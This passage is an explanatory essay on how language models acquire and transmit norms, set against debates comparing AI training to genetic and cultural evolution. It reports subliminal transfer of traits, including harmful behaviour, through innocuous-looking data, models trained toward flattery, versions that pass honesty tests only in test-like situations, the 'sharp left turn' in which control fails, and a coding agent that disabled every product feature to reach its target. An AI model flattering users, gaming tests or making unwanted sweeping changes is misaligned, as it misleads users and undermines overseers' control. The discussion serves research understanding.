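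None of these failures threatened the programme, because researchers could replace one model with another. After the Sudanese result, for example, they supposed that families have different thresholds for giving up cutting. The revision is sensible, but the thresholds could have almost any distribution, so until somebody measures them, the new model is compatible with almost any pattern of cutting rates. It is hard to name a result that would lead researchers to abandon the theory of cultural evolution.

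### How researchers in the field see it

Members of the Cultural Evolution Society share some of these worries. In a survey published in 2017, their most pressing concern was that different specialities fail to read and build on each other's work. This topic, called "knowledge synthesis", was about twice as important to them as the next. Members also complained about the definition of culture, the state of theory and the lack of a shared language.

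Muthukrishna's book *A Theory of Everyone* (2023) presents the field as much more unified than this. Janky is sympathetic to the book's approach but finds "a cluster of interrelated theories" rather than a single theory. One unsettled question is whether selection acts mainly on societies, on smaller groups or on individuals. Henrich compares people in a society to the cells of a body, but Janky points out that people pursue their own interests, can imagine alternatives and are not physically stuck in their positions.

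In *The dynamics of cultural systems*, Jansson (2026) traces the divisions between the main schools to their neglect of how cultural variants depend on each other. Ripped jeans, for instance, can suggest poverty, punk rebellion or fashion, depending on what else people wear and believe. Memeticists struggle to define a unit of culture, attraction theorists struggle to explain where attractors come from, and dual-inheritance theorists struggle to say whether people inherit or learn their biases in copying. Jansson thinks that studying the dependencies between variants would make all three problems easier.

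Variants that fit badly together can create pressure for change. Until 1967, Swedes drove on the left, mostly in imported cars with the steering wheel also on the left. This made overtaking dangerous, which Jansson suggests may have helped bring about the switch to driving on the right. Variants can also become linked by historical accident. Conservative leaders such as Margaret Thatcher once voiced strong concern about climate change, but the remedies involved regulation and subsidies, which suited left-wing parties better. Once the parties had taken sides, voters learned each party's positions as a package.

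These stories are plausible, but such connections are easy to find afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the systems approach closely resembles older network models in sociology, and asks what remains of the analogy with biology. This is a new form of Sober's objection, although a model can be useful even if it is not distinctively evolutionary.

The approach makes at least one testable prediction. In a 2009 model by Alberto Acerbi and colleagues, people are either open to new ideas or conservative. An open person can learn to be conservative, but a conservative person learns nothing new, so can't learn to be open. Two open-minded cousins might both meet a persuasive vegetarian and a teacher who tells them to stick to what they know, but in different orders. The cousin who meets the vegetarian first gives up meat and never goes back, while the one who meets the teacher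 first never gives it up. If real people are anything like this, experimenters should be able to produce lasting differences in what people believe by presenting the same ideas in different orders.

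## What norms do language models take up from people, and pass on?

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting one word, or piece of a word, after another. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. People wrote most of the text these models learn from, so a model can take up their norms and values and pass them on to its users and to other models. Developers have much more control over what a model learns, and in what order, than experimenters usually have over what a person learns.

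Here, "values" refers only to regularities in what a model writes and does. Few of the studies test whether anything like a lasting standard underlies those regularities.

### Where values can enter

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of web pages, books and other documents. Given the words "Guests should take off their", it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue a text about manners in Osaka or Ohio.

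A language model learns from its training text what people do and what they say people should do, including norms that contradict each other. Developers influence this mixture by choosing which texts to include. Languages with many websites also have more influence than those with few, and a custom so obvious that nobody writes about it barely affects the model.

During post-training, developers adjust the model's behavior, first by training it on examples of good answers. People or another model then compare pairs of its answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Values can enter through the developers' guidelines, the examples and the raters' preferences.

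Post-training can also turn a modest majority among raters into near-uniformity. In a standard version of the method, a setting called *β* controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the odds that it gives answer A instead of answer B become:

odds after = odds before × (odds that a rater prefers A)^(1/*β*)

Suppose the model at first gives both answers equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A, so the odds favoring A are 1.5 to 1. If *β* is 0.1, the new odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A about 98% of the time.

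Values can also enter a model after training. A company can put instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation, and some models keep notes from earlier conversations. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic Large Language Models* that this kind of learning during use is becoming more important.

### Whose values do models express?

Early comparisons of language models' answers with surveys of people found a Western slant. In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues compared answers from OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with national survey data and found that they resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

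If this slant came from the developers' own culture, Chinese models should lack it. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviews conflicting evidence on this. In some studies, Chinese models scored higher on collectivism and American models higher on individualism. But Haslett and colleagues (2025) suggest that even Chinese models may be closer to American values. One possible reason is that developers in both countries draw on much of the same English text.

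The language of a question can also affect the values a model expresses. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) describes experiments by Lu, Song and Zhang on GPT, from OpenAI, and ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu. They gave both models standard psychological tests, collecting 100 answers to each test in English and 100 in Chinese. Both models' Chinese answers gave more weight to relationships, harmony and context than their English answers did. Telling a model to answer as a Chinese person shifted its English answers in a similar way.

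This result is compatible with a Western slant. Suppose Americans average 3 on a scale of collectivism and Chinese people average 7. A model that scores 2.5 in English and 4 in Chinese has shifted in the expected direction, but is still closer to Americans in both languages.

Hu and colleagues got much less orderly results. They tested GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, along with an image generator from each company, on eight tasks in English and Chinese. Of the 18 comparisons they list, the difference between American and Chinese models fitted the pattern among people in seven and contradicted it in nine. The difference between English and Chinese prompts fitted it in eight and contradicted it in seven. In one task, similar to the rabbit and carrot question given to rice and wheat farmers, the models chose which two of three things go together. GPT-4o made more of the relational choices typical of East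 Asians than ERNIE did, and the language of the prompt made no clear difference.

The two studies used different tests, which may explain some of the conflict. Many of the contradictions in Hu and colleagues' results came from tasks about images and emotions. In a more conventional test, where the models judged why a colleague kept arriving late, the language of the prompt shifted the answers as expected. So the language of a question probably affects some answers without giving the model a consistent cultural outlook.

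Hu and colleagues also report that in the emotional tasks the models often adopted the same relentlessly positive "helpful assistant" manner, which they attribute to post-training. The arithmetic above shows how post-training could have this effect, but they tested only finished models, so they can't separate the effects of the two stages of training. Uniform answers also make it hard to compare a model with a country, because people in a country disagree. A model that always gives the majority's answer can match the average citizen but doesn't represent people with other views.

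### What models say and what they do

Young children say they should share equally, but they only start doing so much later. A model's answers to a questionnaire might be just as poor a guide to how it behaves. Lu and colleagues went a little beyond questionnaires by asking models to recommend an advertisement for insurance. When prompted in Chinese, the models were more likely to pick a slogan about the family's future than one about the customer's own. This task is closer to what people use models for, but the models were still choosing between sentences.

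In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) tested how six small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families behaved in simulated conversations. Each model had to get something from a character with a cultural background from China, France, Japan, New Zealand or Saudi Arabia. A larger Gemma 4 model played the character and was supposed to grant the request only if the smaller model followed the relevant unstated norm, such as handing over a business card with both hands.

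After each conversation, a judge scored the learner −1, 0 or 1. In one version, the learner then wrote down the norm it had inferred and received these notes in later conversations. Its weights never changed. Keeping notes generally improved the models' conduct, and notes written after a whole conversation worked better than notes revised at every turn. The improvement also carried over to new situations.

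The learners were able to work out unstated norms, although the score gave them a strong hint when they had broken one. The same model played the character and judged the learner, so behaviour that matched the model's misconceptions about a culture could be judged correct. And because following the norm always brought a better score, the experiment can't show that the learners internalized it. That would require testing whether they kept to the norm after the scores stopped.

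### Retelling stories

People prefer to pass on some kinds of content, such as disgusting stories and warnings of danger. In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield tested whether ChatGPT, then based on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, had similar biases. They took stories from earlier transmission-chain experiments with people and had the model summarize each one, then summarize its own summary. It tended to keep details that were negative, social, threatening or consistent with gender stereotypes, much as people do.

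The most likely explanation is that such content is common in human writing, though post-training could also have contributed. The model was following an instruction to summarize, so the experiment doesn't show what it would pass on without that instruction.

In 2024, Jérémy Perez and colleagues ran longer chains with several models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, and tracked properties such as how positive or toxic the texts were. Texts that began differently often drifted towards similar levels, as cultural attraction theory predicts. The drift was stronger when the instructions were open-ended, such as continuing a story, than when the model only had to rephrase the text. Checking single answers can therefore miss a small bias that becomes large after many retellings.

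### Traits that travel through numbers

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that this can pass on a trait even when the text is unrelated to it. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They kept only the properly formatted numbers and trained a second copy of the same original model, the student, on them. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

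The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, among others. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that broadly harmful behaviour could spread in the same way. One proposed explanation is that a model's weights link unrelated outputs, so that making certain numbers more likely also makes "owl" more likely. A model with different weights would have different links, which would explain why the effect in these experiments depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or a very similar model.

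van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, but found almost none in Ministral 8B. It also varied between traits. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, Qwen students named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for students of an ordinary teacher. Yet students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. A statistical test could barely distinguish one teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, so inspecting the data would probably not have revealed the preference.

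Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA saves computation by training a small addition to a model's weights and leaving the originals unchanged. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, the effect depended on the size of this addition and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a Qwen student named the wolf in 50% of answers with the prompt used in its training but only 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% before training. They couldn't check whether the same holds for the GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains them for customers.

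Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a trait survives a chain of ten students. Each student was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained only on numbers generated by the previous model in the chain. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers, and the rate then fell by about a tenth per generation, to 21.1% for the tenth students.

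Each student started from a model that never mentioned owls in 300 answers, so the mathematics of iterated learning suggests the preference would eventually vanish. The decline was slow, but it might be faster in a typical chain, because Vo and colleagues picked two of their three teachers for producing an unusually large share of usable numbers.

Without the usual system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, so a test of behaviour alone would have missed the trait. But their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' did.

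Transmission can also be inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes come to favour something similar to what the teacher favoured. These experiments mostly concern simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, and a broad value like fairness might spread less easily or not at all.

### Conventions among groups of agents

Developers also let models act as agents, which take actions and respond to the results, often alongside other agents. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024, journal version 2025), Ashery and colleagues gave groups of agents the same kind of naming game that Centola's team had given people. The agents ran on three versions of Llama or on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they earned points for choosing the same name. Although the agents met in random pairs and remembered only their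 recent encounters, the groups settled on shared names.

Groups settled on some names more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start. This could happen if agents choose evenly between two names at first, but after a mismatch switch from B to A slightly more often than from A to B. Over many rounds, the whole group would move to A. Testing a single agent's first choice would therefore not show which name a group would settle on.

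A committed minority of agents could also overturn an established name. Studies of people offer little guidance on how large that minority must be, since the estimates Ashery and colleagues cite range from 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes to 30–40% for gender conventions in company leadership.

Agreeing on a name benefits everyone, but many norms require restraint. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents harvest a shared resource that regrows, like fish in a lake. In an invented example, a lake can hold 1,000 fish. If the agents leave 500, the stock grows by 100 before the next harvest, but if they leave 200, it grows by only 64. Each agent gains by taking more, but they all lose if the stock collapses.

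Agents could give up some of their own payoff to punish others, and they saw how some of their peers had acted and fared. After each round, they proposed a rule in ordinary language and voted on it. The researchers didn't tell the agents how harvests led to payoffs, partly because the models' training data may have described such games, and the models could repeat the textbook solution. Several language models could sustain cooperation through punishment and social learning, but they differed systematically in how well. A group's norms therefore depend partly on which model its agents run on, as well as on the rules of the game.

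*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a more open-ended simulation. Its agents, some running on GPT-5.1, live for a limited time on a grid, where they gather energy, talk, reproduce and leave behind texts that later agents can read and revise. The agents developed cooperative norms, divided up work and tried to set up governments, and some texts grew into families of revised versions.

It is hard to tell how much of this was new. The agents' training text presumably included many constitutions and rule books, so they could have drawn on those when writing rules rather than discovering that rules were useful. Another language model, the AI Anthropologist, also helped identify the norms, and it may be biased toward finding familiar human institutions. A stronger test would look for norms that suit the grid world but have no obvious human precedent.

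In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that AI systems learning from each other could develop shared practices people can't understand.

### From machines back to people

Machines already affect what people learn from each other. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses its title to mean culture that machines generate or mediate. Recommendation systems influence which songs and opinions people encounter, chatbots pass on what people have written, and some programs produce ideas of their own. After AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the quality of professional players' moves, which had barely improved since 1950, rose suddenly. Players adopted some of the program's moves and developed others that neither people nor the program had used before.

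The 2026 experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether a machine's discovery can persist after the machine is gone. The 1,155 participants each made ten moves through networks whose links added or subtracted points. Always taking the best immediate reward earned at most 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400, for a total of up to 2,650.

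The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three of the first eight players were machines running a small program that had learned by trial and error over thousands of attempts. The program did not involve language. Later participants saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

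Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy. In all 15 populations that mixed people and machines, someone in the next generation learned it from the machines, and in nine it persisted in every later generation. Between about 30% and 50% of people in each later generation of the mixed populations could describe the strategy in writing, which means many understood what they were copying.

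In an earlier experiment, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, an algorithm improved people's performance only temporarily. People also seemed to copy its solutions less often than equally good human ones. The 2026 team had to adjust its task during pilot studies, because people found simple strategies without help and couldn't pass on complicated ones. Machine discoveries may therefore last only within a fairly narrow range of difficulty.

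The strategy spread because participants could see who had scored highest, and 87% of them chose that player. People rarely have such a score for values. Lu and colleagues worry that people in Singapore or Malaysia who use models in English may absorb individualistic values without noticing. Their experiments measured only the models' answers. Testing for an effect on users would require following them over time and comparing them with similar people who use the models in another language or not at all.

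## Is culture or genetic evolution the better analogy for how AI acquires values?

Experiments on today's language models can't show what values a much more capable system would have, so researchers often reason from cases they know better. The most influential argument of this kind compares training an AI system to natural selection. Its critics think human learning, including learning from culture, is a closer match.

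### The argument from natural selection

Natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes, yet hardly anyone wants to spread their genes for its own sake. People want food, sex, friendship and status, and many use contraception. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, infers that training a system on a simple target needn't make it pursue that target. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (Pope, 2022) quotes him as writing that this is "what happened in the only case we know about".

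Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the mechanism in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A squirrel could in principle hoard nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter, mate in spring and pass on its genes. But it would need to understand winter, hunger and mating, and squirrels had to survive winters long before any of them could understand such things. Selection favoured an instinct to hoard instead. Similarly, sweet foods were usually nourishing for our ancestors, so a liking for sweetness was a workable substitute for caring about nutrition. Now that sweets are cheap, eating whatever tastes best is bad for people's health.

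In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, AI developers play the role of natural selection, reinforcing behaviour they like without knowing what inside the model produces it. Their main current example is flattery. Training often rewarded flattering answers, and the training data didn't distinguish helping users from getting them to say they were helped. Yudkowsky and Soares think models have acquired something like an impulse to flatter, which becomes dangerous when a user is at risk of psychosis. They expect a far more capable system to have many such misdirected drives and to cause human extinction as a side effect of pursuing them.

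Flattery is weaker evidence for the evolutionary argument than it seems. Training can go wrong because developers reward something other than what they want, or because a model ends up pursuing something other than what they reward. The evolutionary argument concerns the second problem. If raters liked flattery, the model learned what they rewarded, and the fault lay in the ratings. A model would be more like the squirrel if it kept flattering users who had asked it to stop, after long training in which flattery earned low ratings.

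Some critics deny that evolution failed. There are about 8 billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so humans are very successful by the standard of natural selection. But a population's size doesn't show what its members want, and the Swedish families who chose to have fewer children left fewer descendants.

### The proponents' own doubts about the analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that training closely resembles evolution. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they point out that natural selection had to build the whole brain from a genome of about 3 billion DNA letters, or 750 megabytes. Developers instead use gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each of a model's weights would affect its errors, then adjusts them all. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each,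 over a thousand times as much as the genome.

They think this difference makes human-like kindness less likely in AI. Our ancestors did better if they seemed to be good friends, and the simplest way for a few genes to achieve this was to make people who really were good friends. People also had to seem honest before they were clever enough to tell when lying was safe. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so a model could give the friendly response in every familiar situation without feeling anything like friendship. They add that a model can learn to predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk.

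They think training AI systems in simulated hunter-gatherer tribes wouldn't solve the problem, because even a second run of evolution would probably produce different values. They also advise caution with biological analogies in general.

This argument is coherent, but it weakens the comparison with squirrels. Squirrels acquired an instinct because they had no concept of winter and their genes couldn't easily supply one. Before post-training begins, a language model has learned a lot from its training text about what people mean by "helpful" and "honest". Developers' examples might still fit several concepts equally well, so the model could learn the wrong one. But children face the same problem when they see guests take off their shoes and have to work out why.

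### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that evolution shaped human values only indirectly. It selected genes that build brains which learn and find certain things rewarding, and each person's values form as their brain learns from experience. Gradient descent changes a model directly, much as learning changes a brain.

Pope also thinks evolution had almost no chance of making people value genetic fitness. Selection needs variation, and no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so none could have cared about it more than others did. People do come to value things they can see and think about, like children and dogs.

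There is also far more evidence about human learning than about human evolution. Humans evolved once, long ago, in conditions researchers know little about. Billions of people have formed values since, and researchers can watch this happen. In a rough weighting of evidence for predicting AI, Pope gave 60% to human learning, 4% to evolution and the rest to sources such as economics and machine learning. He later moved much of this weight to results from machine learning.

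Pope's reading of human learning is fairly hopeful. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without them, and giving that person great power wouldn't change this. He accepts that people don't simply maximize reward. Most people would not press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a family member, because they would keep the values they already had. The same stability in an AI system would be good only if the system had learned the right values.

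A later post, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), criticizes the usual reading of the taste for sugar. That reading treats modern people as if evolution had trained them in one environment and then moved them to another. But someone who eats too many sweets today grew up with sweets and learned to like them. Pope compares this to training a second model on different data rather than using the first model in new conditions.

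Readers of the 2022 post raised good objections. One asked Pope to imagine a snake with human intelligence growing up in human society. He agreed that it would probably learn very different values, because its brain would find different things rewarding. This concession is important because a language model may have even less in common with a child than the snake does. Another reader pointed out that differences in ability among people are small compared with the gap between insects and humans, so human learning is weak evidence of how values change as intelligence increases greatly.

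Wei Dai, another commenter, observed that evolution instilled only values that were easy to instil, and that it had millions of attempts with little risk that any one would end in catastrophe. Nora Belrose replied that food and love were easy targets because people get frequent feedback about them, and that developers can give AI frequent feedback too. Her point seems right for everyday conduct that developers can check, but it is less reassuring about rare situations with very high stakes, where Dai's worry about having few attempts matters most.

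### How much faster is culture than genes?

Some researchers also use human history to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's capabilities suddenly improve across many fields while the methods for controlling it stop working. Human abilities seem to have improved suddenly after a very long period of slow change. Pope thinks culture explains this sudden improvement, and that AI training has no equivalent.

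He starts from the assumption that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 31.5 million seconds a year × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Evolution, by contrast, makes one update per generation. If only 1/10,000 of what people learn passes into lasting culture, that still leaves:

1.26 billion ÷ 10,000 ≈ 126,000 updates

So culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once people could pass on even a little of what they learned, progress suddenly sped up. AI developers don't discard learning on this scale, because they use most of their computing power to train one large model rather than billions of short-lived learners whose knowledge disappears. Pope therefore sees no similar speedup for an AI system to gain by preserving lost learning.

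The figures are only illustrative. If one part in a billion survived instead of one in 10,000, culture would be barely faster than genes. The calculation also treats one change in one brain as equivalent to one generation of selection, but a new memory, such as where one left the keys, is hardly comparable to a shift in many genes across a population. It is still plausible that culture changes faster than genes. Lactase persistence took thousands of years to become common, whereas Brazilian soap operas influenced family size within decades.

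Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, disputes Pope's account of what happened before culture. Many animals pass on more than genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers affect their offspring through the womb and through microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. If passing on what brains learn was so valuable, it is odd that evolution left the opportunity unused.

Kulveit suggests that the difficulty of making a key discovery may have held our ancestors back instead. He imagines a world where anyone who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a useful spell. People could easily teach the string to their children, but somebody would have to find it first, and then everything would change at once. Language or some early cultural practice might have been a discovery of this kind. Kulveit argues that since nobody knows, Pope can't rule out a similar jump in AI.

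In Pope's defence, young beavers can't learn from a dam which berries are poisonous, and wild apes don't seem to copy each other's techniques closely. The older channels may therefore have carried too little general knowledge to matter much. But if language made the difference, this partly supports Kulveit, because language could have been the sort of discovery he describes. Another reply to Pope is that AI systems might reach a level of understanding at which the text they have already learned from suddenly becomes much more useful to them.

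Pope accepts that AI progress could become very fast if AI systems contribute to AI research, or if they seek out and refine their own training data. He considers the second route riskier, because models get their values mostly from data, and repeatedly training on their own output could lead them away from human values. Since he already allows for rapid progress, it wouldn't by itself show that he was wrong, but a sudden gain in ability that made existing alignment methods fail would be evidence against him.

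### Where the cultural analogy fits

People acquire culture by learning during their lives, so culture and lifetime learning aren't really competing analogies. The table compares both with genetic evolution and model training.

| | Genetic evolution | Cultural transmission | Lifetime learning | Model training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes | Skills, beliefs and norms | One person's habits, beliefs and desires | One model's weights |
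| What is inherited | DNA | Whatever learners copy or rebuild from others | Nothing, unless the person teaches it | Text, methods and sometimes weights from earlier models |
| What selects | Survival and reproduction | Learners' preferences, sanctions and the success of groups | Rewards and surprises | Prediction errors, then ratings and scores |
| Who chooses | Nobody | Learners, teachers and authorities | Partly the learner, partly parents and teachers | Mostly developers and raters |
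| What drives the learner already has | None, since genes don't learn | Human ones, such as hunger and a liking for approval | The same human drives | None before pretraining, then tendencies learned from text |

The cultural analogy is strongest when comparing what is transmitted. A model learns from text in which people state their norms, give reasons for them and argue about them. Genetic evolution has no equivalent, since nobody told ancestral humans to care about genetic fitness. Like a child, a model also encounters norms that contradict each other and has to work out what they require in new cases.

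The analogy with culture is weakest on motivation. The Victorian child who learned to enjoy standing up for adults already liked smiles and attention, whereas a model doesn't like approval or anything else when training begins. Post-training may produce what looks like a wish to please, but the model won't necessarily keep trying to please once its responses are no longer rated.

Models also don't choose whom to copy. Suppose 100 web pages repeat an anonymous remark and one page contains the view of a respected elder. A person might give the elder's view more weight. Unless its developers filter the pages, a model trained on them gets 100 times as much practice predicting the remark as the elder's view. Training can teach a model to recognize which sources people respect, but during pretraining the model doesn't use that knowledge to decide what to learn from.

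Finally, parents and teachers can't adjust a child's brain directly, whereas developers can train a model on the same example thousands of times or go back to an earlier version. Overall, culture seems the better guide to which norms a model will express. Genetic evolution is a useful warning that rewarding behaviour may not produce the intended motive, but it does little to help predict which motive will appear instead.

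### Selection among AI systems

Gradient descent adjusts one model at a time. Selection in a more familiar sense happens between models, when developers train several versions and release the one that tests best, customers choose some products over others, and companies copy the ones that sell.

This process can spread a trait that no developer intended, even if users don't realize they are selecting for it. For example, if two chatbots start with equal numbers of users, and the more flattering one keeps 95% of its users each month while the other keeps 90%, the flattering one will have about 66% of the remaining users after a year. If other companies then imitate it, the process has all three of Darwin's ingredients for natural selection.

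Safety tests can also select for the wrong thing. If a company discards every version of a model that fails an honesty test, it keeps the honest versions, along with any that are honest only in situations like the test. This matters more the more often the company repeats the same test and discards the failures.

Animal breeding may be a closer comparison than evolution in the wild, because developers can look ahead and choose for a purpose. Like developers, breeders also get traits they didn't intend, such as breathing problems in dogs bred for flat faces. But choosing one model version out of ten conveys at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of information, far less than a model learns from its training text. Selection between versions is therefore unlikely to build complicated values from nothing. It can more easily change the relative strength of tendencies that training has already produced.

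### Are models agents at all?

Both analogies assume that a model can acquire values of its own. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans reject this assumption in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have accumulated. A market price, for example, compresses a huge amount of detail about what people want and what goods take to produce. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote and on the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers.

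According to Farrell and colleagues, intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and devise new goals. They argue that current models don't do this and won't if they are made larger, although other kinds of AI system might one day. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) goes further, claiming that language models don't have goals even in the sense that a thermostat does, and that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. He thinks fearing that models will become uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library catalogues going feral.

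On this view, a model has values only in the sense that a library does, through what it contains and what is easiest to find. This emphasizes who chooses the training text and who owns the model. It also suggests a danger that models could make culture more uniform, because they are most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare ones. Farrell and colleagues add that designers might counteract this by having models with different perspectives debate each other.

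Developers now routinely place models inside systems that act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes such a system, which keeps files of its observations, beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary language. The model summarizes the observations, adds the summary to the beliefs, and then writes a plan that fits the beliefs and desires. The paper describes this as practical reasoning. Underwood, in *The marionette theater of AI*, describes agents on social media that make plans and take notes to remember people, though they sometimes forget to take them.

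Critics see only imitation in AI systems. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports their objection that these systems have no goals apart from the prompts they receive. *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) quotes Farrell, who wrote in August 2025 that models had improved but that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had begun to play down talk of human-level AI. Executives' statements are poor evidence either way.

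In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They point out that using an optimizer to adjust a model's weights during training doesn't make the finished model an optimizer. They also cite research suggesting that models become less coherent the longer they reason, which would make them unlikely to pursue a hidden goal consistently.

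The coding agents of 2026 are a harder case for this view. Willison (2026) relays the experience of a team that gives such agents a great deal of autonomy. When the team had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra apply fixes from a security review, their product stopped working because Astra had switched off every feature, marking each one to be turned on again after the fixes. This is one second-hand story, and it may describe a temporary step that the agent never finished. But the agent changed the product in a way the team hadn't wanted to reach a target they had given it, which a library catalogue can't do.

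A coding agent may also run a test, read the error, change the code and repeat until the test passes, much as a thermostat keeps correcting the temperature until it reaches the setting. So Shalizi's strongest claim seems wrong about the whole system, even if it is right about the model inside it. The more moderate claim is more plausible, since people still supplied the goal in these examples. But a social technology can still do harm. A bureaucracy, for example, can keep working towards a target that nobody in it thinks is sensible.

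### What each analogy predicts

The evidence so far bears on some predictions much more than others.

| Analogy | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic evolution | Models acquire substitutes for the intended goal, which lead them astray in new conditions | Flattery fits, but developers may have rewarded it directly |
| Culture | Models express the norms of the people whose text they learn from | Early surveys found a Western slant, but results for Chinese models conflict |
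| Lifetime learning | Models value what training rewarded, and keep those values as they become more capable | Flattery fits the first part. The second is untested for systems far more capable than people |
| Cultural technology | Models have no goals of their own and make culture more uniform | Models often give uniform answers, but agents that work towards a target are harder to explain |

Flattery appears twice because both the evolution and lifetime learning analogies can explain it. Training may have produced a crude impulse to flatter, or the model may have learned that flattery earned approval. Some findings fit none of the four analogies well. For example, a preference for owls passed between models through lists of numbers, and children don't pick up preferences that way.

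Pope proposes a useful test of whether a given method of increasing capability makes a given alignment method less effective. The test would show whether particular advances undermine control, but not which analogy best explains a model's values.

A more direct experiment would train four models, one on each combination of two collections of text with different norms and two kinds of feedback. Researchers would then test the models in situations that neither the text nor the feedback had covered. Culture would be the better analogy if the models' choices followed the text, and lifetime learning would be if they followed the feedback. If the models consistently pursued something that neither had encouraged, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares.
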